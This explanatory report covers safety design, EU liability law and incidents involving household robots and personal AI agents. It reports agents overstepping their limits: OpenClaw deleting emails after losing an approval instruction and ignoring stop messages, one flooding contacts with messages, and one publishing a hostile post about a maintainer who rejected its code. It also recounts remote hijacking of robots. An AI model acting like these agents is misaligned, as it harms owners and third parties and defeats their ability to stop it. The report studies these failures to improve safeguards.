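# Designing safe unattended autonomy for individual owners without professional oversight

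## What an individual owner cannot do that a company can

A machine or program runs unattended when nobody is watching it or ready to step in within seconds. Ports and mines have used driverless machines for years, with staff in a control room. Individual owners now run robot mowers, robot vacuum cleaners and small driverless tractors unattended, as well as personal agents, which are AI programs that act for their owner through email, files, accounts or a browser. These owners have no control room or staff, so the company or project that designs the system (the maker) has to build into the product much of what a business would leave to its employees.

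A household with two working parents has a robot mower that cuts the lawn on weekdays while everyone is out, and a personal agent that sorts the family's email overnight and can send and delete messages. A smallholder works four hectares of vines alone, sells the grapes and some wine, and runs a driverless machine that mows and sprays between the rows while she is in the cellar or at the market. Privately owned systems like these have already failed. An agent deleted its owner's email, and an outsider took control of a robot mower. But the household and the smallholder are both in a weak position before any fault appears.

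### What a company's staff do

A company's trained operators know how a machine normally runs and which situations it handles badly. In a household, one parent may have unpacked the mower and learned the app, but a grandparent or a twelve-year-old may be the one at home when it behaves oddly. A smallholder who can repair a hydraulic hose may still be unable to tell a positioning error from a steering fault.

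Live monitoring is probably the largest difference. Companies staff it in shifts, but a household runs its mower while the parents are at work and its agent while they sleep, when alerts go to a silenced phone. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 2,880 in an eight-hour night. A company operator who notices a mistake within a minute has about six actions to correct, while a household that notices it in the morning may have to correct all 2,880.

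Most of these systems also keep logs, and a well-run company assigns someone to read them. Much of a log's value lies in its record of near misses, such as a mower that crossed its boundary by half a metre and came back, or an agent that tried to open a folder it had no reason to use. A company can treat these as warnings before any damage occurs. A household never sees them because the log is a long file of technical entries, so the household learns of a problem only when something is damaged.

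Companies also use change control, which means testing each change before it goes live, recording it, and keeping a way to undo it. In a household, a mower can install an update overnight and then run software that nobody has tried on that lawn. The surroundings can change too, such as when a neighbour takes down a fence, or a parent connects a second email account to the agent and forgets about it.

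When something goes wrong, a company has a person on call, a written procedure and someone with authority to shut the system down. The parent who learns of a fault while at work has to find out how to stop a running agent, using a phone between meetings. The smallholder may be forty minutes' drive from a machine that has stopped across a farm track. Individual owners also have no one auditing them, so an obstacle sensor can stay off from May to October without anyone asking why.

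Many companies leave their logs unread, so their advantage is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests. Owners can also stop their machines with less disruption. A warehouse that halts its robots loses money every minute, while a household whose mower parks itself for two days only has to tolerate longer grass. Makers can supply some of the missing functions remotely, such as fleet-wide monitoring and staged updates, but their servers lack information about each owner's surroundings, such as the fence next door.

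### Why watching is not the remedy

Asking owners to watch their systems more closely is unlikely to work well, because people are poor at monitoring even when it is their paid job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge first described the problem in full in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and similar systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and do the remaining tasks, which tend to be the hard ones. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade with disuse, so the operator is out of practice when abnormal conditions require them to take over.

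"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that the most reliable automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training that person. A company can pay for simulators and refresher courses, while a household whose mower has worked without trouble for two hundred afternoons has little reason to keep watching it. The paper is about professional operators, so it is only indirect evidence here, but families seem no better placed in any respect. Asking the owner to approve each step creates a related problem called approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many requests start approving them without reading them.

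### What the product has to do instead

If the owner cannot give the system the attention it needs, its settings and behaviour have to compensate. This starts with the defaults, the settings that apply if the owner changes nothing. They replace some of the configuration that a trained operator would have done.

A boundary limits how far a mistake can spread while nobody is watching. For the mower and the vineyard machine, it is usually a geofence, a boundary defined by position that the machine must not cross. For the agent, it is a software limit on the files, accounts, sites, money or contacts it can reach.

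Even within its boundary, a system will meet cases it handles badly. It can then decline to act because it is too unsure or the action is too risky (abstention), or pass the decision to a person or a separate checker (escalation). An agent can easily combine the two badly, for example by escalating a decision at midnight, getting no answer, and then acting on its own judgment.

A system that cannot continue safely needs a safe state to fall back to. For the mower, that means being parked with the blades off. For the email agent, it might mean leaving drafts unsent and deleting nothing more. The safe state also depends on the surroundings, since turning the blades off is not enough when a vineyard machine has stopped across a public road.

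All of these matter most before an irreversible action, one whose effects the owner cannot reasonably undo. Sending a message and spraying a chemical are both irreversible. Whether deleting a file is irreversible depends on who owns it, since a company with nightly backups can restore the file within hours but a household without backups cannot. A maker who copies a list of "safe" actions from business software will therefore include some that are unsafe for individual owners.

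### What EU law asks, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act legally requires much of this professional oversight for systems it classes as high-risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Some of these duties fall on the maker, who under *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The design must also let overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which is close to Bainbridge's point.

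The other set of obligations falls on the "deployer", whoever uses the system under their own authority. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the staffing rule unchanged from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

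Article 2(10), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, exempts natural persons from these duties when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". The maker's duties remain, so a high-risk product sold to families would still need oversight features. Few household products are likely to qualify as high-risk, though. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, do not exclude consumer goods as such. But a product becomes high-risk only if its AI is a safety component, or is itself a regulated product, and if the law also requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission expects that most smart-home appliances will not meet these conditions, and it does not count purely financial loss as a danger to health, safety or property. Much of what an email agent can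 do wrong therefore falls outside this route to high-risk classification.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use, and the draft guidelines cover more systems on this ground. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude such uses, which is true of many personal agents. Excluding these uses only in the terms of service would not help a maker whose marketing promotes them. The guidelines are still a draft and are not binding.

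The smallholder's case is less obvious. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 13* excludes only "personal non-professional activity" from the notion of deployer. Growing grapes for sale is professional on any ordinary reading, and Article 2(10) contains no threshold of size or turnover that would exempt a very small farm. Its word "purely" also leaves little room for someone who grows mostly for the family and sells the surplus. The smallholder is therefore a deployer, and until July 2026 that would have suggested that Article 26 applied to her if her machine counted as high-risk.

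Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act no longer apply to the vineyard machine or the household's mower. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into Section B of the Act's Annex I, to which only a handful of other articles apply. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an explanatory page on the amendments, describes the protection as relocated and not dropped. That is right about makers, because the new rules must reflect Article 14 and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. But the new rules don't have to reflect Article 26, so even after 2028 nothing in this transfer will require the smallholder, who could only have appointed herself, to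 appoint a competent overseer.

The duties in Article 26 could still apply to her under Annex III, for example if she let an agent rank job applications from seasonal pickers. The Parliament and Council postponed those duties as well, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

| High-risk duties for | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
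| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A model already on the market before the duties take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. One obligation already applies to the smallholder. Deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, but she has no staff and nobody else operates AI for her.

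### Who pays for damage

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective and caused harm, not on whether anyone was overseeing it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes the manufacturer liable without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while older ones, including a mower someone already owns, stay under the 1985 rules. Software counts as a product, and a recital, as reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, extends this to cloud software and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

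If the manufacturer sits outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and failing both, against the firm that stored and shipped the goods. A seller who cannot name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month becomes liable itself. No contract term can remove the claim. What the claim covers is narrower than an owner might expect. Assuming that a defect caused the harm:

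| What happens | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The mower injures a neighbour's child | Yes | Personal injury, whoever owns the machine |
| The mower catches fire and burns the garden shed | Shed yes, mower no | The defective product itself is excluded |
| The agent wipes the family photographs | Yes | Data not used professionally |
| The agent wipes the smallholder's invoices | No | Professional data |
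| The vineyard machine tears out her vines | No | Property used only for business |
| The agent pays a fraudster | No | Lost money alone is not covered damage |

Smallholders are poorly served because their use is too professional to qualify for the personal-use exemption or much of the compensation, yet they have no more staff than a household.

The rules on evidence make claims easier for people who cannot read a log. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose the evidence it holds in an understandable form. The court presumes a defect if the maker refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Makers also remain liable for defects caused by their own updates, or by the lack of a safety update that was within their control. In judging a defect, courts consider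 foreseeable use and the needs of the product's intended users, so a maker who sells to households will struggle to argue that a trained operator would have caught the fault. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly to blame, which could include an owner who had switched off a safety feature.

Volunteers who supply free and open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt from product liability, so a hobbyist whose home-built agent runs on such code may have nobody to claim from. A directive also generally gives people no claim against a private company until national law implements it. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian blog post for small businesses, Januschewsky (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not yet put the necessary bill before parliament.

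The third gap concerns financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive covers harm to people but does not address lost funds, and reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear an AI agent's losses. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped with claims outside product liability, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October lawmakers had split over whether to revive such rules. For now, a household whose agent sends its savings to the wrong account has to rely on its contracts and national law.

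## What has gone wrong with home robots and personal agents

Most known security failures in home robots happened because the maker's system accepted commands from someone who was not the owner. Robot mowers also injure animals they fail to detect. In most personal agent failures, the owner had willingly given the agent access to an inbox or a messaging account, and the agent used that access in ways the owner did not want.

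### Robots that obeyed a stranger

The most serious case involves Yarbo, which sells a yard robot for about $5,000. Its tracked base weighs about 90 kilograms and mows grass, blows leaves or clears snow, depending on the attachment. On 7 May 2026 Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, published evidence that anyone with access to one robot had access to all of them. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) described watching Makris take over a robot in upstate New York while it was mowing and steer it with an on-screen joystick. Makris was tracking more than 11,000 robots worldwide. The broadcaster WFMD reported roughly 6,000 affected robots, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

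Every Yarbo robot had the same root password, which gives full control of its computer. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that if an owner changed the password, the next firmware update reset it. Every robot also had a remote tunnel that let Yarbo's engineers connect to it to diagnose faults. AHA's *Persistent undocumented backdoor access in Yarbo robot* (2026), an entry in a public register of software vulnerabilities, records that owners could not turn this access off in the settings and that it survived a factory reset. Neither installing updates nor resetting the device, the two remedies a household is most likely to know, fixed these problems.

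According to Makris, a remote command could also release the emergency stop after someone had pressed the red button on the machine. Hollister did not test this, and the technology site TechSpot's summary also relies on Makris. Hollister did test whether the robot would stop for a person. With one owner's permission, he lay on the ground while Makris drove the robot towards him in reverse with the blades off. It climbed onto his chest and pinned him down until Makris backed it away. No built-in protection overrode the dangerous command in that run, but a single run in reverse is weak evidence about how well the robot avoids people in normal mowing.

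The robots also revealed their owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister checked this by driving to addresses in California, where one owner, Wayne Yu, confirmed that the passwords were his. The robot that pinned Hollister to the ground belonged to Matt Petach, a retired network architect who had put it on an isolated guest network. This would have made it harder for an intruder to reach the rest of his home network, but it did not protect the robot itself.

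Makris could find no security contact at Yarbo, and customer support described the remote access as a safe feature that only the company's engineers would use. Security researchers generally avoid publishing their findings before the faults are fixed, but Makris did so because he doubted that Yarbo would act without public pressure. Publishing early carried a risk for owners, but the company's tone changed within a day. In a statement by its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann, Yarbo (2026) accepted that the core findings were accurate and that its initial reply had not reflected their seriousness. It had temporarily disabled the tunnels and reset the root passwords.

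Yarbo initially planned to keep remote access for authorised staff, with more protection, but a few days later Kohlmann promised that owners would get the feature only if they chose to install it (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*). In a progress update, Yarbo (2026) said it had retired the shared root password and revoked the shared credentials for the tunnel. In a second phase, it gave each robot its own credentials and restricted each account to the robots its user owns or has permission to use. The US cybersecurity agency's advisory of 11 June, *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (CISA, 2026), warned that an attacker could potentially send commands to the whole fleet.

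These repairs address the main faults, but owners have to take much of this on trust. An owner who disconnected the robot for safety has to reconnect it to receive the fix. Yarbo will not give owners the new root passwords. This is sensible for security, but it makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that the tunnel is gone. Hollister noted that Makris might be able to check the changes. Yarbo's three notices do not mention the emergency stop. Better access control makes it harder for a stranger to send the command that releases the stop, but the company has not said whether that command still exists.

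Yarbo said it had designed the robot to restore certain deleted files so that nobody could disable a critical service by accident. This is a sensible precaution for a machine without a technician nearby, but it also made the remote-access software hard for owners to remove. Yarbo now says it is reviewing which files the robot should protect.

### Camera vacuums

A fault on a company's server can expose thousands of homes even if nothing is wrong with the robots. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026), the servers should have given him access only to his own robot, but they gave him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, including their live camera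 feeds and microphones. He says he could also have compiled floor plans of the homes.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* attributes this to a validation error on its servers. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, and says the activity it observed came mainly from researchers' testing. It told Popular Science that it had deployed fixes on 8 and 10 February 2026 and that owners didn't need to do anything. A maker can repair a server fault for all owners at once, but owners can't see such a fault and can protect themselves only by keeping the robot offline or not buying it.

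Accounts of the discovery differ. DJI says its own review found the error in late January, before two researchers reported it. Popular Science says Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, which then contacted the company. The number of exposed devices is also uncertain. TechSpot reports more than 10,000 DJI devices. The error also affected some of DJI's power stations, which may account for part of the difference.

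DJI lists three security certifications for the Romo but does not say whether the vacuum already held them while the error existed, so they are little help in judging whether certification would have caught the error. Azdoufal used a coding assistant, and Popular Science points out that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws, so makers can no longer assume that an obscure flaw will stay hidden.

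In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities, whereas neither the Yarbo nor the Romo case produced clear evidence that a malicious outsider had entered a home. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports that a vacuum owned by Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, started making noises like a broken radio signal. He saw in the app that someone was using its camera and remote control. He reset his password and restarted the robot, but it moved again almost immediately, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son. Swenson switched it off and never used it again.

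On the same day, another X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles. Five days later, one in El Paso shouted slurs at its owner until he unplugged it. Nobody outside the company knows how many robots the attackers controlled. A quieter intruder might have watched for months, because researchers had found that they could remotely disable the sound meant to warn people that the camera is on.

Ecovacs told Swenson that the likely cause was credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. This explanation is incomplete because the camera and remote control also required a four-digit PIN. In December 2023, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had publicly shown that only the app checked the PIN, not the server or the robot. They had warned Ecovacs beforehand. The company later said it had fixed the flaw, but Giese told ABC News that the fix was insufficient.

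If Ecovacs was right that the attackers used stolen passwords, a unique password might have kept them out. Resetting the password did not remove an attacker who was already in. Turning off the power did, but somebody has to be at home to do that. Swenson also struggled to prove what had happened. He said a senior Ecovacs employee told him three or four times that he should have made a video, which few people would think to do while a stranger was shouting at their child.

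### Animals that mowers fail to detect

A mower can also do damage while working normally for its owner. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) ran 18 models of robot mower into dead hedgehogs from Danish rescue centres. They tested each model on four sizes of animal, from dependent young to large adults, in three positions, for a total of 216 tests. Every mower had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, including models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. No mower detected the young animals under 200 grams, although some were small enough to pass under the blades without visible injury.

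How much damage the mowers did to larger hedgehogs depended heavily on the model. Some nudged the animal and turned away, and a few consistently did no damage. Others drove over it, causing injuries from small puncture wounds to disembowelment. Rasmussen and colleagues found less damage from mowers with front-wheel drive, skid plates, or pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass.

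*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) covers 19 mower models, none with a camera. The researchers used hedgehogs weighing 250 to 600 grams, the size of young animals that have recently left their mothers. Some models injured the hedgehogs and others did not. One mower turned away without touching the hedgehog, but the researchers could not reproduce this and suspected that the mower had detected something larger in the background, such as their camera.

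This later study found little evidence that any of the technical features affected the risk of injury, so the 2021 findings on blades and wheels are less certain. A buyer therefore cannot judge a mower's safety for wildlife from its list of features. Test results for the particular model are a better guide, and the 2023 study proposed a standard test that would provide them. Newer models were generally less harmful.

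In both studies, researchers aimed the mowers at hedgehogs, so the results show what happens when the two meet but not how often they meet in gardens. Tests on dead hedgehogs also don't account for live ones sometimes running away.

*Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) covers 370 hedgehogs with cuts, reported over 16 months by 71 contributors, most of them small care centres. Some of the cases dated from earlier years. At least 175 of the animals died in care or were euthanised, which is 47% of the total and 59% of those whose fate was known. The true number of injuries is probably much higher, because many large centres did not take part and injured hedgehogs often hide.

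Robot mowers are a plausible cause of many of these injuries, but Berger could not prove it. German noise rules ban most powered garden tools on Sundays, while quiet robot mowers may run at any time. If other tools were mainly responsible, fewer fresh injuries should appear on Sundays, but the data showed no such drop. This evidence is only suggestive because the differences between weekdays were not statistically significant. Tools such as string trimmers could still account for a substantial share of the injuries.

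*Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the Greens in the German parliament, is less cautious and attributes the rising number of cut injuries among hedgehogs to robot mowers. It cites a law firm's website for figures of about 400 injured and up to 40 dead hedgehogs in Leipzig in 2024. These figures add to the evidence that many hedgehogs are getting hurt, but they do not establish how many of the injuries come from robots.

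Owners can easily miss this harm because the mower runs unattended. Hedgehogs are active at night, when the owner may be asleep with the mower running, and a wounded animal can crawl away before morning. In Berger's data, people found at least 60% of the hedgehogs more than twelve hours after the injury. An owner could run a mower for years without seeing any sign of injured animals, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

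Cameras may now be making mowers safer. Husqvarna's *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* describes a system launched in 2026 that uses AI to identify and avoid objects, even at night, but gives no test results. Ebner and colleagues report that five models in a 2025 German test did not avoid hedgehogs reliably, but that recent tests of new models show substantial progress, especially in mowers that combine cameras with laser sensors. Their summary is secondhand, but they want stricter rules for mowers, so they had little reason to exaggerate the progress.

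A camera helps only if the software can recognise a small, still, dark shape in time to stop. The camera-equipped mowers of 2021 still had to touch the animal to detect it. Most mowers already in gardens also lack the new systems. For these, Rasmussen and colleagues advise mowing only in daylight and checking the lawn first. A schedule can limit mowing to daylight, but an unattended mower has nobody to check the lawn. Some Husqvarna models can park automatically from sunset to sunrise if the owner turns this on in the app.

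### The missing count of injured people

No official body appears to publish a count of people injured by home robots. Hospitals and safety agencies record injuries from lawn mowers and household appliances, but a total for "lawn mowers" is of little use here unless it separates robotic mowers from push and ride-on mowers.

Without such a count, nobody can say how many injuries robot mowers cause per machine or per hour of mowing, or whether they are safer than the mowers they replace. The robots may well be safer, since no operator stands next to the blades, but they can also run while children are playing and no adult is paying attention. If one maker's model caused five times as many foot injuries as another's, buyers would have no easy way to find out.

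Mowers must meet safety requirements, and in the hedgehog tests some stopped their blades when the animal's body lifted the front of the machine. Such requirements reduce the risk, but meeting them does not show how often mowers injure people in real gardens.

### Agents that misused their access

The best-known incidents with personal agents in early 2026 involve OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that runs on a computer the owner controls and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps.

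In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta, wrote on social media that OpenClaw had deleted over 200 of her emails. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then let it look at her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a task becomes too long, the agent's software compresses the context by replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the agent lost her instruction to wait. It went on clearing the inbox without that safeguard. Yue noticed and sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

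Weeks of successful testing gave Yue confidence, but the tests could not have revealed this fault because the test inbox was too small to trigger compression. Her requirement for approval existed only as a sentence in a conversation. If the system had blocked the agent from deleting anything without a separate confirmation, losing that sentence would have done no harm. Her messages to stop had a similar weakness, since they were also just text and nothing forced the agent to obey them.

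The software was more at fault than Yue suggested when she called the incident a rookie mistake. She is a specialist, she had tested the agent first and given it a clear instruction, and she was watching, which is more than most households would do.

An agent can do similar damage by sending messages. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, told Bloomberg that he had given OpenClaw access to his iMessage account and that it then sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and other contacts. The public accounts do not fully explain why, but a cap of, say, ten messages an hour would have stopped the flood early whatever the cause. A list of approved recipients would have spared the other contacts.

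OpenClaw has the same access problem as the robots. At the end of January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 installations that anyone could reach from the public internet. Many required a secret token, so reaching an installation was not always enough to control it. But an agent's control page may give access to its owner's email, files and saved passwords, so one weak or missing check could expose all of these.

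The person who sets up the agent has more control than a Yarbo or Romo owner had. The agent runs on the owner's machine, and the owner can keep it off the public internet. This independence protects owners from a maker's mistakes. But people often want to reach their agent from a phone, and an online guide may show them how without explaining the risk. There may also be no company that can repair every installation overnight, as DJI could with its servers, so owners are responsible for fixing their own mistakes.

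In another case from February 2026, an agent harmed someone who had no connection with its owner. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. He rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent that used the name MJ Rathbun, because the project wanted a human involved in such contributions. The agent then looked into his background and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives. It later posted an apology.

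Shambaugh wrote about the episode on his blog. The agent's owner, who stayed anonymous, later contacted him and denied telling the agent to write the attack or reading it before publication. Nobody has independently confirmed this, so the owner may have played a larger part. Either way, the agent could publish statements about a named person without anyone's approval, and other people may copy a post before its author takes it down. Shambaugh could not have prevented this because he had not installed the agent and could not control its settings.

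### What failed in each case

These cases involve failures in four safeguards. Access control failed in the Yarbo, Romo and Ecovacs cases, and was at risk in the exposed OpenClaw installations. Perception failed in the mowers that hit hedgehogs. The three agents that deleted emails, sent messages or attacked a maintainer lacked firm limits on what they could do. The means of stopping the system failed for Yue and, if Makris is right, for Yarbo's owners. Physical boundaries can also fail, as when a private drone hit a firefighting aircraft, although a person was flying it.

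Failures of access control can affect many more people than other failures. An agent that loses an instruction usually harms one owner and perhaps that owner's contacts, while a shared password or a server error can expose every customer at once. A maker with limited time should therefore probably fix these shared weaknesses first, then work on the stop control, because it limits the damage from faults that nobody predicted.

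The cases are not a representative sample. Journalists are more likely to report a hijacked mower or an embarrassed AI researcher than a mower that damages a flower bed, and security researchers can find faults only in the products they examine. Several articles may also describe the same discovery. For example, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its Romo figures from Popular Science.

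Incident databases have the same biases and can add errors. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers*, an entry in an AI incident database, contains AI-generated text that classifies the Yarbo case as an incident that directly led to harm. Part of the entry places the researcher, Makris, in the mower's path, but he was in Germany, and it was Hollister who had agreed to lie there. The cases below are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

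| Incident | Missing safeguard | Could an ordinary owner have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yarbo robots open to remote control | Separate credentials for each robot, and remote access that owners can turn off | Only by keeping the robot offline |
| Yarbo emergency stop released remotely (according to Makris) | A stop that only someone at the machine can release | No, except by keeping the robot offline |
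| DJI Romo homes exposed | A server check that each user owns the robot | Only by keeping the robot offline |
| Ecovacs vacuums taken over | A PIN check by the server or robot | Perhaps, with a unique password, if Ecovacs was right about the cause |
| Hedgehogs injured by mowers | Detection without contact, and no mowing at night | Partly, by mowing only in daylight and checking the lawn |
| Yue's emails deleted | A technical block on deletion without approval, and a stop that does not depend on the agent | Partly, by withholding permission to delete if the software allowed it |
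| More than 500 messages sent | A cap on messages and a list of approved recipients | Yes, by not connecting the messaging account |
| OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet | Private access by default, with a clear warning before any change | Yes in principle, but many would not know how |
| Hostile post about Shambaugh | Human approval before publication | The agent's owner could have, but Shambaugh could not |

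## Whether owners keep the settings they are given

Some of the safeguards missing in these failures are settings, such as whether a mower may run at night or whether an agent must ask before it deletes anything. A good default protects only the owners who keep it. People tend to keep defaults, but less reliably than the research's reputation for large effects suggests, and many turn off a default that keeps interrupting their work.

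### How strongly a default steers a choice

Defaults owe much of their reputation for influencing choices to studies that compare opt-in, where people get an option only if they ask for it, with opt-out, where they get the same option unless they refuse. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 such comparisons covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

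The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If the outcome follows a bell curve, a d of 0.68 puts the average person in the opt-out group above about 75% of the opt-in group. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. Suppose 40 of every 100 mower owners would turn on a ban on night mowing themselves. If the ban were already on, then with an average effect about 67 of the 100 would leave it on and 33 would turn it off.

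Most designers can't rely on getting the average effect, though, because results varied widely. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 of the 58 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and lowered uptake in two. Chance accounted for only about 2% of this variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices, but these and the other factors Jachimowicz and colleagues checked left most of the variation unexplained. In a separate meta-analysis, *The Nudging Effect of Default Options*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) also found that defaults work, but less well in Eastern than in Western cultures.

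Psychologists have proposed three reasons why defaults work: changing one takes effort, people may read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, and they may treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss. To compare these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger each one. Effort made no measurable difference to the size of the effect. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, although the second result weakened in a stricter analysis.

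Effort may still matter for a mower or an agent, because the pooled studies rarely varied how hard it was to opt out, whereas real systems vary it a great deal. Chile, for example, used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement. Changing a setting three menus deep in an app is harder than ticking that box but easier than getting a statement notarised.

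How much people care about the choice probably matters too. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the same researchers suggest that defaults work best where preferences are weak, and give search engines as an example. Google has paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars to be the default in their browsers. By contrast, *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes a study of parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus. When the parents had to opt in, 75% accepted, but only 52% did when vaccination was the default. Few owners have a view on how long an agent should stay logged in, but most care whether the grass is cut by Saturday, so they are probably more likely to keep a default login period than a default that delays mowing.

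A default can also keep people from an option they would choose if asked. White and colleagues cite an experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default and 79% when they had to choose for themselves, but only 42% when the default was not to donate. Most of the gap between the two defaults came from people who would have agreed if asked. Owners may likewise go without a safety feature they would have chosen if it ships switched off.

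### Doubts about the size of the effect

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented without removing any options. Research on nudges is affected by publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results are more likely to be published. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 results by Mertens and colleagues estimated the average effect of nudges at d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected the same data for this bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), and the average fell to 0.04.

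The correction weakens the evidence for defaults less than the evidence for other nudges. Mertens and colleagues had grouped defaults with other changes to the structure of a choice. The corrected estimate for that group was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. The estimate for nudges that only supply information fell to zero in both analyses.

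Jachimowicz and colleagues had run their own check for missing default studies, which suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing. Adding estimates for them raised the average effect to 0.80 rather than lowering it. They advised caution because such checks can mislead when results vary this much.

The near-zero average is still disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post on the same 447 results, argues that it depends on the corrected models' assumption that true effects are spread evenly around their average. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a model centred near zero implies many unpublished negative ones. Those may exist, but the same pattern would appear if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. The post estimates that about seven in ten of the significant positive results would hold up in an exact repetition.

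A smaller review gives some reason to think that defaults are among the more effective nudges. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* reports that researchers looked at 78 attempts to get diners to eat less meat, and only the 12 that changed the default worked. Twelve is a small number, and choosing a meal is very different from choosing machine settings. Still, the doubts about nudging in general don't justify dismissing defaults, though they are a good reason not to plan around the 0.68 figure.

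Time pressure may explain part of the variation. In a series of experiments, White and colleagues asked people whether they would give ten cents to charity, and allowed some of them two seconds to decide and others as long as they liked. Across all their studies, with 2,359 participants:

| Time to decide | Donated when donating was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default |
|---|---|---|
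| Two seconds | 78% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 61% | 51% |

The default's advantage shrank from 45 points to 10. Some participants with two seconds may have failed to click in time, which would have left the default in place, although they did not report feeling less able to respond. Participants with unlimited time took only about six seconds on average in the two experiments that reported it. The stakes were also trivial, and the researchers suggest trying larger sums.

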